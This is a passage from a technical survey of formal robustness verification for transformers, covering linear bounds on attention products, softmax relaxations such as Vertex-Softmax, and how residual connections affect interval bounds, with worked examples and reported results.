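| qk − 2t | 0 | −5 | −3 | −3 | −1 |
| qk − 4t | −1 | −7 | −5 | −1 | −1 |

For qk, P₁ gives an exact bound and P₂ gives a looser one than plain interval arithmetic. For qk − 4t, the minimum moves to t = 1, the corner where P₂ touches the surface, so P₂ is exact and P₁ is loose. Both planes have the same average gap, so it cannot be used to choose between them.

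Huang, Wei and colleagues make the general point that a proof succeeds or fails at the input where the margin is smallest, so the gap at that input is the one that matters. Finding that input would solve the original problem, so it isn't known in advance. They therefore leave the planes adjustable and tune them while the verifier runs.

### Mixing planes and tangents

Their simpler method averages the two lower planes:

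(1 − w)P₁ + wP₂, with w between 0 and 1.

A weighted average of two lower bounds is also a lower bound. In the example, the average equals −1 + 4wt. When we bound qk − 2t, setting w = 1/2 cancels the t terms and gives a lower bound of −1, whereas each plane alone gives −3.

Every such mix has the same average gap, rs. Conversely, every lower plane with the smallest average gap is one of these mixes. Such a plane must equal the product at (a, B) and (A, b), so it can only rotate about the line through those two points, and the mixes are exactly the rotations that stay below the surface. The upper planes have a matching family with its own weight.

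A large network has one or two such weights for every product. The final bound on the margin is a differentiable function of all of them, so Huang, Wei and colleagues raise it by gradient descent. To keep each weight between 0 and 1, they write it as a sigmoid of an unrestricted number. The same procedure can narrow the intervals at each layer by minimising their total width. The problem is not convex, so the search can end with a worse bound than the fixed planes give, even though the family includes those planes.

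Their other method starts from a quadratic bound. Write x = m + ru and y = n + sv, where m and n are the midpoints and u and v lie in [−1, 1]. Then

xy = mn + nru + msv + rs·uv,

and only the last term needs a relaxation. Since u² and v² are at most 1,

uv ≥ uv + (u² + v²)/2 − 1 = (u + v)²/2 − 1.

The right-hand side is convex, so every plane tangent to it is a valid lower bound. The same reasoning gives the upper bound uv ≤ 1 − (u − v)²/2. Because u² averages 1/3 over [−1, 1], the average gap is two thirds of rs for the quadratic bound, compared with rs for a plane.

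That looks like an improvement of a third, but a verifier that works with linear bounds cannot keep the quadratic. It can keep only a tangent, and for a single product a tangent never beats the best mix. In the new coordinates, and leaving out the factor rs, the mixes are −1 + α(u + v) with α = 2w − 1 between −1 and 1. The tangent at a point where u + v = z is

−1 + z(u + v) − z²/2.

If z lies between −1 and 1, the mix with α = z has the same slope and is higher by z²/2. If z is above 1, P₂ is at least as high everywhere on the rectangle, and if z is below −1, P₁ is. Keeping both planes would be better still, with an average gap of rs/3, half that of the quadratic.

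### Gains on small sentiment models

Huang, Wei and colleagues tested both methods on models that classify reviews as positive or negative, using one to three attention layers with four heads each. The reviews came from Yelp and from SST, a collection of film-review sentences. Each test instance was a sentence with one position whose embedding could vary, and there were 60 instances from Yelp and 50 from SST. For each instance, they searched for the largest certified radius, which took about 15 verification queries. The table shows the average radius in straight-line (l2) distance. The fixed planes are those of Shi and colleagues.

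| Data and layers | Fixed planes | Tuned tangents | Tuned mixes | Gain from mixes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp, 1 | 0.3065 | 0.3179 | 0.3232 | 5.4% |
| Yelp, 2 | 0.2109 | 0.2108 | 0.2213 | 4.9% |
| Yelp, 3 | 0.1300 | 0.1356 | 0.1415 | 8.8% |
| SST, 1 | 0.4657 | 0.4306 | 0.4680 | 0.5% |
| SST, 2 | 0.3291 | 0.3351 | 0.3362 | 2.2% |
| SST, 3 | 0.2706 | 0.2728 | 0.2786 | 3.0% |

The mixes beat the tangents in every row, as the comparison for a single product suggests, although that comparison does not strictly carry over to a whole network, where the planes pass through many further relaxations. The gain is small but consistent. On three-layer Yelp models, the mixes gave the largest radius in 58 of 60 instances. They also take longer, with one query on a three-layer model taking up to 100 seconds, compared with up to 21 for the fixed planes.

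A separate test on a three-layer network used a radius of 0.3, which was too large to certify on average, and measured interval widths after each of the six sets of products. The tuned planes gave narrower intervals, and their advantage grew with depth. The rs rule predicts this growth, because narrower intervals after one layer shrink both half-widths in the next. If both half-widths shrink by 10%, the average gap falls by 19%.

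### Fusing the planes with a ReLU

In May 2026 Liu, Zhang and Zhao reached the same family of planes by another route. Their paper, *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, introduces a method called BuFFeT. It starts from the observation that the higher of the two lower planes is always a valid bound, and that a ReLU can express it:

max(P₁, P₂) = P₁ + ReLU(P₂ − P₁).

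A verifier cannot carry this maximum through the network directly, for the same reason that it keeps only one lower line per ReLU. But it can relax the new ReLU like any other. A lower bound on the product needs only the lower line αz, and this gives

P₁ + α(P₂ − P₁) = (1 − α)P₁ + αP₂.

This is the same mix as before, with α in place of w. Setting α = 0 gives the planes of Shi and colleagues, and α = 1 gives the other pair. The ReLU form allows the use of many known techniques for choosing α.

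Liu, Zhang and Zhao try two of them. The rule-based version uses DeepPoly's smallest-area rule, which sets α = 0 when |l| is larger than u and α = 1 when u is larger, where [l, u] is the range of the ReLU's input. The formula they print for l and u has a flaw. P₂ − P₁ always runs from −4rs to 4rs over the rectangle, so |l| always equals u and the rule never selects either plane. In the example, P₂ − P₁ is 2q + 2k − 4, which runs from −4 to 4. The gains they measured must come from something outside the printed rule, perhaps a tighter range for the ReLU's input or the way the code breaks ties.

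The optimised version tunes every α by gradient descent to raise the lower bound on the margin, and stops once the bound is positive.

BuFFeT was tested on ten models, again for Yelp and SST. Eight were transformers with one, two, three or six layers and eight heads, and two were versions of TinyBERT, a compact four-layer relative of BERT. Each model had 140 tasks, for 1,400 in all. Each task let the embedding of one word vary, with distance measured as the sum of the absolute changes in its coordinates (l1).

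With one layer, both versions performed about as well as the fixed planes on SST and slightly better on Yelp. With six layers, the certified radius was up to 1.8 times as large for the rule-based version and up to 3.6 times for the optimised one. On TinyBERT the best improvement was about 2.7 times. The gain on a typical task was smaller. The rule-based version did worse than the fixed planes on a few tasks, and the optimised version did worse on one.

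The average times, in seconds, were as follows.

| Data and model | Fixed planes | Rule-based | Optimised |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST, 1 layer | 0.06 | 0.09 | 5.77 |
| SST, 3 layers | 1.05 | 1.76 | 101.72 |
| SST, 6 layers | 11.38 | 12.57 | 973.50 |
| SST, TinyBERT | 4.30 | 5.27 | 281.07 |
| Yelp, 1 layer | 0.08 | 0.13 | 2.68 |
| Yelp, 3 layers | 0.92 | 1.26 | 77.61 |
| Yelp, 6 layers | 8.05 | 9.43 | 673.42 |
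| Yelp, TinyBERT | 2.29 | 3.34 | 175.38 |

The optimised version took 34 to 97 times as long as the fixed planes because every step of the search repeats the whole bound computation. In one Yelp example, the search started from random values of α. It proved the property after about 100 steps but needed about 600 to give a better bound than the fixed planes. Liu, Zhang and Zhao suggest starting from the fixed planes instead, which would avoid some of this work. In another example, where the fixed planes failed, the search found a proof after about 800 steps.

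Choosing planes better therefore helps little in a shallow model and considerably more in a deep one. The rule-based version offers the better trade-off, with up to 1.8 times the radius for 10 to 70% more time. But certified radii were small to begin with. In Shi and colleagues' experiments on three-layer Yelp models, the average l2 radius was only 7% of the distance to the nearest single word that changed the answer. The true safe radius may be well below that distance, since vectors between words could change the answer at a smaller distance, but a gain of 9% is unlikely to close much of the gap. The six-layer models in the BuFFeT tests also used a simplified normalisation that does not divide by the standard deviation, so the results do not show how much better product bounds help when full normalisation adds its own error.

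### Keeping the product exact

No choice of planes could have proved that the minimum of qk − 2t in the earlier table is 0. At the centre of the rectangle, any convex lower bound on qk is at most the average of its values at two opposite corners, so it lies at least rs below qk there. To get a tighter bound, a verifier has to keep the product itself.

Polynomial zonotopes can scale a generator by a product of powers of the shared variables, such as ε₁² or ε₁ε₂, as well as by a single variable. *Learning from Uncertain Data* (2024) notes that multiplication is exact for polynomial zonotopes but not for ordinary ones. *Formal Verification of Graph Convolutional Networks with Uncertain Node Features* (Ladner, Eichelbeck and Althoff, 2024) uses them for networks that pass information along the edges of a graph. When the edges are uncertain, such a network multiplies an uncertain matrix by uncertain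 features, much as attention multiplies weights by values.

The multiplication is ordinary algebra. One of the examples from Ladner and colleagues amounts to

(ε₁³ + 0.1ε₂)² = ε₁⁶ + 0.2ε₁³ε₂ + 0.01ε₂².

In the running example, qk becomes 2t + t². Subtracting 2t leaves t², whose minimum is 0, so the bound is exact. Keeping t² also helps when a verifier compares scores. If one score is 2t + t² and another is t², their difference is 2t, which lies in [−2, 2]. An ordinary zonotope that replaced each t² with a fresh variable covering [0, 1] would give [−3, 3].

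Even when the polynomial is exact, the bound may not be, because the verifier still has to find the polynomial's minimum. Bounding each term separately takes little computation, but it can give a loose bound. For t² + 2t it gives 0 − 2 = −2, while the plane P₁ gives the true minimum of −1.

Zhang, Huang and colleagues use this term-by-term approach for attention scores. They work with constrained polynomial zonotopes, which also allow equations between the variables. For a polynomial with constant c, linear coefficients aᵢ and a symmetric matrix H of second-order coefficients, their upper bound is

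c + Σᵢ |aᵢ| + Σᵢ max(0, Hᵢᵢ) + 2 Σᵢ<ⱼ |Hᵢⱼ|.

The third term uses the fact that a square is never negative. On first-layer scores, this bound was within 0.5% of the largest value a strong attack found.

Much of the benefit comes from cancellation within a score. Suppose a query is (x₁, x₁) and a key is (x₂, −x₂), with x₁ and x₂ in [−1, 1]. The score before scaling is x₁x₂ − x₁x₂ = 0. The polynomial's terms cancel before the verifier bounds anything. Planes bound the two products separately, and even the best mixes of planes give a lower bound of only −2.

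In general, let q = W_Q x and k = W_K x, apart from constants, with every coordinate of x within ε of its centre, and let M = W_QᵀW_K. Bounding the second-order terms of the exact polynomial one by one gives a total width of

ε²( Σᵢ |Mᵢᵢ| + 2 Σᵢ<ⱼ |Mᵢⱼ + Mⱼᵢ| ).

(The paper's formula leaves out Mⱼᵢ.) For planes, Zhang, Huang and colleagues give a limit of 2ε² Σₘ ‖W_Q,ₘ‖₁ ‖W_K,ₘ‖₁, where each factor is the sum of the absolute values in row m of its matrix. The exact width never exceeds this limit, because terms of opposite sign can cancel inside M. But this comparison leaves out the linear terms. When they are included, a good plane can still give the tighter bound, as t² + 2t shows.

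Zhang, Huang and colleagues tested whether each position keeps its most-attended token when every embedding varies slightly. Softmax preserves the order of the scores, so it is enough to show that every other token's score stays below the top token's. On a model with 1,218 parameters, exact products certified 85.0% of cases in the first layer, compared with 72.5% for CROWN and 57.5% for IBP. Random sampling and gradient attacks changed the most-attended token in all the remaining cases, so no sound method could have certified more. On a somewhat larger model, exact products certified about 28 percentage points more than CROWN on average. In the first layer of GPT-2, where normalisation precedes the scores and adds some error, exact products certified 70.2%, CROWN 43.5% and IBP 52.3%, and attacks showed that at most 72.7% could be certified. These improvements are larger than those from tuned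 planes, but they concern a single layer's attention, not the model's answer, and the experiments did not compare exact products with tuned planes on this task.

Multiplication can greatly increase the number of generators, because two factors with h₁ and h₂ generators produce up to h₁h₂ cross terms. In BERT-tiny, if all 128 coordinates of each token's vector vary, a score between two positions has 128 × 128 = 16,384 cross terms, and multiplying those by a value with 128 generators would give more than two million. Zhang, Huang and colleagues therefore keep the largest cross terms and replace the rest with a box. The result is exact if all the cross terms are kept, and treats them as plain intervals if none are. In their tests, keeping 16 was enough for nearly exact results when combined with constraints from softmax and normalisation.

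Exact products are most useful in the first attention layer, where the scores can be true polynomials in the input. Softmax, normalisation and activations are not polynomials, so each must be approximated before the next layer's products are computed. Zhang, Huang and colleagues say that carrying polynomial zonotopes through successive layers is intractable at the scale of BERT. For deeper layers, they replace the earlier layers with a linear approximation and estimate its error by sampling, which is weaker than a proof.

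## Bounding the softmax

Once a verifier has bounded the products, it has an interval for every attention score. In a row with K tokens, let sⱼ be the score of token j and aⱼ the attention weight that softmax gives it. Suppose K = 3 and each score lies in [−1, 1]. Then aⱼ is largest, at 0.787, when sⱼ is 1 and the other two scores are −1. It is smallest, at 0.063, when sⱼ is −1 and the other two are 1. This range is exact for each weight taken separately, but it leaves out the constraint that the three weights sum to one.

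### Four steps in a row

Shi and colleagues split softmax into operations they could already bound. They bound each exponential exp(sⱼ), add the results to bound the sum S, bound the reciprocal 1/S, and bound the product of exp(sⱼ) and 1/S with the planes from the previous section. Every step is sound, but each loses some of the information that the numerators add up to exactly S, which is the only reason the weights sum to one.

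Bounding each exponential above by a chord and below by a tangent brings back the dependency problem, because an upper bound on a₁ then uses the chord for exp(s₁) in the numerator and the tangent for the same exp(s₁) in the denominator S.

Summing the exponentials to get S also sums the gaps between their upper and lower linear bounds, so the bounds on S get looser as the row gets longer. A chord and a tangent then bound the reciprocal 1/S, and the equation S · (1/S) = 1 no longer holds exactly under these bounds.

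The product step lets exp(sⱼ) and 1/S vary independently over a rectangle, although a larger exponential always means a larger S. In the example, the exponential lies in [0.37, 2.72] and the reciprocal in [0.12, 0.91], so the rectangle has a corner where the weight would be 2.46. The planes are also loose far from that corner. When all three scores are 0, every weight is 1/3, but the planes would put each weight between 0.20 and 0.70 even if the first three steps were exact. The lower bounds would then add up to 0.60 and the upper bounds to 2.09, while the weights themselves add up to 1.

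The DeepT method, which Bonaert, Dimitrov and colleagues (2021), in *Fast and precise certification of transformers*, built on zonotopes, extends the rewritten weight from the earlier two-token example to any number of tokens:

a₁ = 1 / (1 + Σₘ≠₁ exp(sₘ − s₁)).

This form needs no product, but a verifier still has to relax the exponentials and the reciprocal with straight lines. *Convex Bounds on the Softmax Function with Applications to Robustness Verification* (Wei, Wu and colleagues, 2023) gives linear bounds that combine the advantages of both methods. At equal scores in the example, where the weight is 1/3, these bounds place it between 0.117 and 0.907. The upper bound is looser than the constant 0.787, which takes almost no work to compute. Each weight also has its own denominator, so the bounds don't link one weight to another.

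### Adding the constraint back

A verifier can restore the link between the weights by imposing Σⱼ aⱼ = 1 as a separate condition. Wei and colleagues note that DeepT did this, while the method of Shi and colleagues did not. In a zonotope, the condition is a linear equation in the shared variables and can narrow their ranges. For example, if a₁ = 0.5 + 0.3ε₁ and a₂ = 0.5 − 0.3ε₁ + 0.1ε₂, the weights sum to one only if ε₂ = 0, which removes the extra uncertainty in a₂.

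*STR-Cert* (Shao, Fesser and Kwiatkowska, 2024) combined linear bounds with the constraint that the weights sum to one, for models that read text in photographs. Each weight equals one minus the sum of the others, so lower bounds on the others give an upper bound on it. With the linear bounds above, this lowers the upper bound at equal scores from 0.907 to 1 − 2 × 0.117 ≈ 0.767.

The constraint is especially useful for sums of weights. Zhang, Huang and colleagues use it to prove that a chosen group of tokens always receives at least a certain share of the attention. In the three-token example, adding the smallest possible weights of tokens 2 and 3 gives a lower bound of only 0.127 on their combined weight. But token 1 never gets more than 0.787, so the other two always get at least 0.213, which is the exact minimum.

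### Relaxing softmax as a whole

Imposing the constraint afterwards does not remove the errors that build up over successive relaxations. Wei and colleagues reduced these errors by taking the logarithm of a weight:

log a₁ = s₁ − log Σₘ exp(sₘ).

The last term is the log-sum-exp function, which is convex (it curves upward), so log a₁ is concave. As with the quadratic bounds on products, a verifier can use any plane tangent to a concave upper bound or a convex lower bound. Wei and colleagues therefore look for bounds with these shapes. A final exponential turns log a₁ back into a₁. For the upper bound, they keep log a₁ exact and replace only this exponential with a chord. For the lower bound, they keep this exponential and replace the exponentials inside the sum with chords. They take a tangent plane only after these replacements, so they linearise once instead of at every step.

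The table shows how much this helps in the three-token example when all scores are 0 and the true weight is 0.333. The method in the third row also linearises only once, but it uses the sum of exponentials and its reciprocal instead of the logarithm.

| Bound on one weight | Lower | Upper |
|---|---|---|
| Constant range | 0.063 | 0.787 |
| Linear bounds at every step | 0.117 | 0.907 |
| Sum and reciprocal, linearised once | 0.117 | 0.701 |
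| Log-sum-exp, linearised once | 0.216 | 0.540 |

Wei and colleagues proved that, before linearisation, the log-sum-exp upper bound is never looser than the reciprocal-based one. Their proof for the lower bound covers only two tokens. For longer rows they offer two variants, and which one is tighter depends on whether a single token dominates.

They tested the bounds on three image classifiers with self-attention, using 500 handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. On the largest model, with each pixel allowed to change by up to 4/256 of its range, linear bounds at every step certified 42.0% of the images and the better log-sum-exp variant certified 70.8%. On a transformer that classifies film reviews, the gain never exceeded 2.2 percentage points, so the softmax was probably not the main source of looseness in that model's bounds.

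*GaLileo* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2024) bounds each weight directly between a pair of planes, with no intermediate functions. A weight rises with its own score and falls with every other score, so it is smallest at a known corner of the score box (the set of all score vectors that the intervals allow). The lower plane equals the weight at that corner. Along each edge from the corner, the plane's slope is the shallower of the weight's slope at the corner and the weight's average slope over the edge. The upper plane starts from the corner where the weight is largest and follows the same rule. Because the rule treats each score separately, the computation grows linearly with the number of tokens instead of exponentially.

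They reported certified radii up to 3.24 times as large as those of Shi and colleagues, in about the same time. A version for zonotopes beat DeepT on models with three and twelve layers, but did worse on those with six layers for two of the three distance measures.

However, the printed formula is not always sound. Suppose two tokens have scores s₁ in [0, 2] and s₂ in [−2, 0]. The weight a₁ is smallest when both scores are 0, where it equals 0.5. Raising s₁ to 2 increases it to 0.881, and so does lowering s₂ to −2. The average slope along both edges is 0.19, which is below the slope of 0.25 at the corner, so the formula uses 0.19 for both. At s₁ = 2 and s₂ = −2, the formula's lower bound is then 0.5 + 0.381 + 0.381 = 1.26, which exceeds the true weight of 0.98. The bound fails because moving along both edges at once changes the weight by less than the sum of the two separate changes.

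The upper plane can also fail, even for ordinary inputs. With three scores in [−0.1, 0.1], the formula gives an upper bound of 0.286 at a point where the true weight is 0.290. If the measured radii were computed with the printed formula, they are not certificates. Rezazadeh and Davoodi report that the original code is not public, so it is unclear whether the code uses that formula.

### Vertex-Softmax

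All of these methods bound each weight without considering what the network does with it. Vertex-Softmax, which Rezazadeh and Davoodi published in May 2026, starts from the use instead. When a backward pass from the margin reaches an attention row, the rest of the network has been reduced to one coefficient cⱼ per token, which measures how much attention to token j helps the margin. The verifier needs only the minimum of

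Σⱼ cⱼaⱼ

over the score box. Vertex-Softmax computes this minimum exactly.

Let yⱼ = exp(sⱼ), which lies between Lⱼ and Uⱼ, the exponentials of the lowest and highest possible score. The sum becomes

R(y) = Σⱼ cⱼyⱼ / Σⱼ yⱼ,

one linear function divided by another, or a linear-fractional function. It is also a weighted average of the coefficients, so raising yᵢ pulls the result toward cᵢ.

To see why the minimum lies at a corner of the box, fix every y except yᵢ. Then

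R = (cᵢyᵢ + A) / (yᵢ + B),

where A is the sum of cⱼyⱼ over the other tokens and B is the sum of their yⱼ. The derivative with respect to yᵢ is (cᵢB − A)/(yᵢ + B)². Its numerator does not contain yᵢ, so its sign never changes, and moving yᵢ to one end of its interval never makes R larger. Starting from any minimum, we can do this for one token after another and arrive at a corner that is just as low.

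A box has 2ᴷ corners, which is far too many to check for long rows. Sorting the coefficients leaves only K + 1. Let ρ be the minimum of R. Since the sum of the yⱼ is positive, R(y) ≥ ρ means the same as

Σⱼ (cⱼ − ρ)yⱼ ≥ 0,

with equality at the minimum. So whichever y minimises R also minimises this sum, and here every token has its own separate term. If cⱼ is below ρ, the term is smallest at yⱼ = Uⱼ. If cⱼ is above ρ, it is smallest at yⱼ = Lⱼ. If they are equal, the term is zero and either end will do. Once the tokens are in order of increasing coefficient, the first m therefore have their highest scores and the rest have their lowest. We don't know ρ in advance, but m can only be a whole number from 0 to K. For 128 tokens, this leaves 129 candidates out of 2¹²⁸ corners.

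The algorithm sorts the coefficients and subtracts the largest upper score from all score bounds, which prevents overflow and leaves every ratio unchanged. It then computes running totals of Uⱼ and cⱼUⱼ from the front of the list and of Lⱼ and cⱼLⱼ from the back. With these totals, each candidate

τₘ = (Σⱼ≤ₘ cⱼUⱼ + Σⱼ>ₘ cⱼLⱼ) / (Σⱼ≤ₘ Uⱼ + Σⱼ>ₘ Lⱼ)

takes only a few operations, and the smallest one is the answer. Sorting takes most of the time, which grows as K log K. For an upper bound, the verifier runs the same algorithm on −c and flips the sign of the result.

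Take the three scores in [−1, 1] again, with coefficients (−1, 0, 1). The four candidates are as follows.

| m | Scores | Σⱼ cⱼaⱼ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (−1, −1, −1) | 0 |
| 1 | (1, −1, −1) | −0.680 |
| 2 | (1, 1, −1) | −0.405 |
| 3 | (1, 1, 1) | 0 |

The exact minimum is −0.680. Bounding each weight separately gives −0.787 + 0.063 = −0.724, which is too low because the two extremes cannot occur together. The first weight reaches 0.787 only if the middle token's score is −1, and the third falls to 0.063 only if that score is 1.

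A first weight of 0.787 and a third weight of 0.063 can't occur together, because the ratio a₁/a₃ equals exp(s₁ − s₃), which is at most e², or about 7.4, while 0.787/0.063 is about 12.4. The sum-to-one constraint doesn't exclude this pair. The two weights add up to 0.850, and the middle weight can be the remaining 0.150 because its range is 0.063 to 0.787. The weights that a score box allows are exactly those that sum to one and satisfy Lⱼaᵢ ≤ Uᵢaⱼ for every pair of tokens. These conditions are all linear, so softmax maps a score box to a set with flat sides, even though it is a curved function.

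In a published example from Zhang, Huang and colleagues, the proof works only with the constraint that the weights sum to one. The three weights lie in [0.5, 0.7], [0.3, 0.5] and [0.2, 0.4], and the task is to prove that the first is always larger than the second. The intervals alone allow both to be 0.5, so the proof fails without the constraint. But the lower ends add up to exactly 1, so the weights must be 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the first is larger than the second by 0.2.

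No weight can reach the upper end of its interval, so these intervals are not the exact ranges of the weights over any score box. When the intervals are exact, the constraint never improves the bound on a difference between two weights, because the other tokens' weights can always make up the remainder. The constraint is therefore most useful for tightening weight intervals that earlier steps have made too wide, and for bounding sums of several weights.

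No method that receives only the coefficients and the score intervals can return a tighter sound bound than Vertex-Softmax. Suppose another method returned a lower bound of −0.6 for the example. The scores (1, −1, −1) are in the box and give −0.680, so the bound would be wrong for any network that can produce those scores. A method could safely return −0.6 only if it had information showing that the network cannot produce them, and the intervals don't contain this information.

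### Gains on image models

In a real network, the values that attention averages are uncertain too, so the coefficients are not fixed. Rezazadeh and Davoodi's verifier, Vertex-CROWN, replaces each coefficient with its lower bound, which is sound because attention weights are never negative. This also removes the need for planes on the products of weights and values.

The comparison with ordinary CROWN used small one-layer attention models in which each square patch of an MNIST image is a token. The binary models distinguish zeros from ones. The radius is the largest allowed change in any pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1. The percentages cover only images that the model classifies correctly.

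| Model | Radius | CROWN | Vertex-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binary, 16 tokens | 0.02 | 73.8% | 91.6% |
| Binary, 16 tokens | 0.03 | 20.3% | 77.8% |
| Binary, 16 tokens | 0.05 | 0.2% | 26.0% |
| Binary, 49 tokens | 0.02 | 84.0% | 97.2% |
| Binary, 49 tokens | 0.03 | 46.5% | 92.5% |
| 10 classes, 16 tokens | 0.02 | 3.3% | 12.9% |
| 10 classes, 16 tokens | 0.03 | 0.1% | 1.2% |

The gains are largest at radii where CROWN starts to fail, since wide score intervals make a softmax relaxation especially loose. With all ten digits, the correct digit must outscore nine others instead of one, and at radius 0.03 even the exact softmax bound certifies almost nothing.

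The advantage shrinks when more of the network follows the attention layer. Rezazadeh and Davoodi also tested a full block, with a residual connection and a feed-forward layer, on Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small pictures of clothing. For each rival class, they took the better of the CROWN and Vertex-CROWN bounds. At radius 0.02, this raised the share of all test images that were both correctly classified and certified from 5.6% to 14.0%. In a similar test on MNIST, an image took 1.13 seconds instead of 0.11. The sorting and the candidates took only about 0.0002 seconds of this, and computing the scores' intervals and the coefficients took nearly all the rest.

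Tuning the relaxations of the whole network can also work better than an exact softmax bound. On a block with several attention heads and a residual connection, α-CROWN, which tunes CROWN's slopes by gradient descent, certified 41.0% at radius 0.03, compared with 33.7% for Vertex-CROWN. At radius 0.05, Vertex-CROWN certified more, 16.3% compared with 6.7%.

### Why long rows are hard

To test longer rows, Rezazadeh and Davoodi generated 600 synthetic attention problems for each row length. They compared Vertex-Softmax with the log-sum-exp bounds and, on short rows, with their own version of GaLileo. The last two columns give Vertex-Softmax's average lower bound on the margin and the average margin under the strongest attack they found.

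| Tokens | Log-sum-exp | GaLileo-style | Vertex-Softmax | Lower bound | Margin under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 12.8% | 16.5% | 18.0% | −0.20 | 0.25 |
| 8 | 2.3% | 3.7% | 5.3% | −0.34 | 0.16 |
| 16 | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.7% | −0.43 | 0.09 |
| 32 | 0.0% | not run | 0.0% | −0.47 | 0.07 |
| 64 | 0.0% | not run | 0.0% | −0.51 | 0.03 |
| 128 | 0.0% | not run | 0.0% | −0.53 | 0.01 |

With 32 or more tokens, no method certified any problem, although the average margin under attack stayed positive. A better softmax relaxation cannot change this, because Vertex-Softmax already gives the best bound that these score intervals allow. Tighter score intervals might help, since the experiment computed its intervals with plain interval products, the loosest option.

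The bounds are also likely to be loose for long rows, even when the score intervals are good. Suppose half the tokens have coefficient −1, the other half have coefficient 1, and every score lies in [−1, 1]. The exact minimum over the box is −0.76, whether the row has 4 tokens or 4,000. The box allows each score to vary independently, so with 4,000 tokens this minimum requires 2,000 scores to be at their highest while the other 2,000 are at their lowest. A real change to the input can rarely do this, because all scores in a row share one query. If only the query varies and it has 64 coordinates, all 4,000 scores depend on those 64 numbers.

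In the MNIST tests, the binary model with 49 tokens was easier to certify than the one with 16, so length alone does not determine how hard a model is to certify. But contexts of thousands of tokens will probably need methods that keep some of the information that score intervals discard.

Interval bounds on the scores don't capture how the scores vary together. Softmax depends only on the differences between scores, so with two scores that are always equal, both weights are 1/2, however much the scores vary. But if we know only that each score lies in [−1, 1], each weight could be anywhere from about 0.12 to 0.88.

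One way to keep such links is to write the weights as polynomials in the same variables as the scores. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Chebyshev Polynomial Zonotope Abstractions for Certified Reachability of Learning-Enabled Systems*, do this with polynomial zonotopes and the log-sum-exp form of softmax. With two tokens, a weight is a sigmoid of the score difference. The Taylor series of the sigmoid around zero converges only for differences smaller than π, so for wider ranges, adding terms makes the approximation worse. Chebyshev polynomials are fitted to the whole interval and don't have this limit, although wider intervals need a higher degree. Xie and Alanwar tested their method on control systems and small classifiers.

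Score intervals also discard the link between scores and values. For example, if the first token's score and value both equal t, where t lies in [−1, 1], and the second token's are both 0, the attention output is t/(1 + exp(−t)), which has a minimum of −0.27. Vertex-Softmax combines the first token's lowest value, −1, with its highest weight, 0.73, and returns a lower bound of −0.73. This bound is loose because the value is −1 only when t = −1, where the weight is 0.27.

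Rezazadeh and Davoodi measured these losses on problems small enough to search a dense grid of inputs. In a single attention row, the exact softmax bound was 0.048 higher than the log-sum-exp bound, but a gap of 0.205 remained. Treating scores as independent caused 0.048 of this gap, and bounding the values separately caused the other 0.157. With two rows, minimising each row on its own added a loss of 0.151, because the rows can have their worst cases at different inputs.

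## Handling residual connections and normalisation

After attention, a block adds its result to the vector it started from. Addition needs no relaxation, but the dependency problem arises again with intervals because both terms depend on the same input.

Suppose x lies in [−1, 1] and a block computes −0.9x. The residual sum is x − 0.9x = 0.1x, which lies in [−0.1, 0.1]. Interval arithmetic adds [−1, 1] and [−0.9, 0.9], which gives [−1.9, 1.9], an interval 19 times as wide as the true range. Each further block of this kind divides the width of the true range by 10 and multiplies the width of the computed interval by 1.9. After ten blocks, the true range has a half-width of 10⁻¹⁰, while the computed interval has a half-width of 1.9¹⁰, or about 613.

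A signal can go through each block or skip it, so ten blocks give 2¹⁰ = 1,024 paths from input to output. If each block multiplies its input by −0.9, a path through k blocks contributes (−0.9)ᵏx. These contributions sum to (1 − 0.9)¹⁰x, but their absolute values sum to (1 + 0.9)¹⁰|x|. Xie and Alanwar show that, in general, interval bounds for small perturbations add up the absolute derivatives of all paths, even though paths with opposite signs cancel. The resulting looseness also grows with depth in trained transformers.

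If the block is linear, a verifier can merge it with the skip connection and work with 0.1x directly. This avoids the loss of precision at each addition, but precision is still lost from one block to the next. Suppose a block acts on two coordinates and computes Wx, where W has the rows (−0.4, 0.6) and (−0.6, −0.4). Then x + Wx is x rotated by 45° and shrunk to 85% of its length. If both coordinates start in [−1, 1], the half-widths after ten blocks are as follows.

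| Method | Half-width after ten blocks |
|---|---|
| Exact | 0.19 |
| Intervals, skip merged with block | 6.2 |
| Intervals, skip and block added separately | 1,024 |

The merged version still grows at every block because a rotated box needs a larger upright box around it. This is the wrapping effect, and Xie and Alanwar use the same rotation to show that intervals can diverge while the true values shrink. In *Make Interval Bound Propagation great again*, Krukowski, Wilczak and colleagues (2024) found that this effect makes interval bounds far from optimal even in networks with linear activations. They came much closer to the optimum with affine arithmetic, which tracks shared variables as zonotopes do. Intervals remain attractive partly because their soundness is easy to prove formally, as *TorchLean* (2026), a formalisation of neural networks in the proof checker Lean, points out.

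### Keeping the cancellation

In a zonotope, x is represented as ε₁ and the block's output as −0.9ε₁, so their sum is exactly 0.1ε₁. Back-substitution gives the same result for linear bounds, because it adds the coefficients of x, 1 and −0.9, to get 0.1 before using any interval. *CNN-Cert* (2018) did this for residual image networks. It bounds each block by linear functions of the block's input, so the skip term can be added directly to those functions.

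Linear bounds computed in a forward pass keep less of the cancellation between the skip and the block than bounds computed in a backward pass. Suppose the block outputs −0.9x, and earlier layers have bounded x between two linear functions of the network's input, with a gap g between them. A forward pass that bounds the skip and the block separately combines the upper function for x with the lower function for the same x, so the gap grows to 1.9g. A backward pass first simplifies the sum to 0.1x, so the gap shrinks to 0.1g. Shi and colleagues describe the same difference for ordinary layers, where the gap depends on the absolute values of the weights in a forward pass and on the weights themselves in a backward pass.

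Nonlinear steps inside the block make the cancellation less complete. If the block computes −ReLU(x), the true sum x − ReLU(x) lies in [−1, 0]. The zonotope rule from the first section replaces ReLU(x) with 0.25 + 0.5ε₁ + 0.25ε₂, where ε₂ is a new variable for the relaxation error. The sum becomes −0.25 + 0.5ε₁ − 0.25ε₂, which lies in [−1, 0.5]. This is tighter than the interval result, [−2, 1], but the ε₂ term remains because the skip term doesn't contain ε₂ and so can't cancel it.

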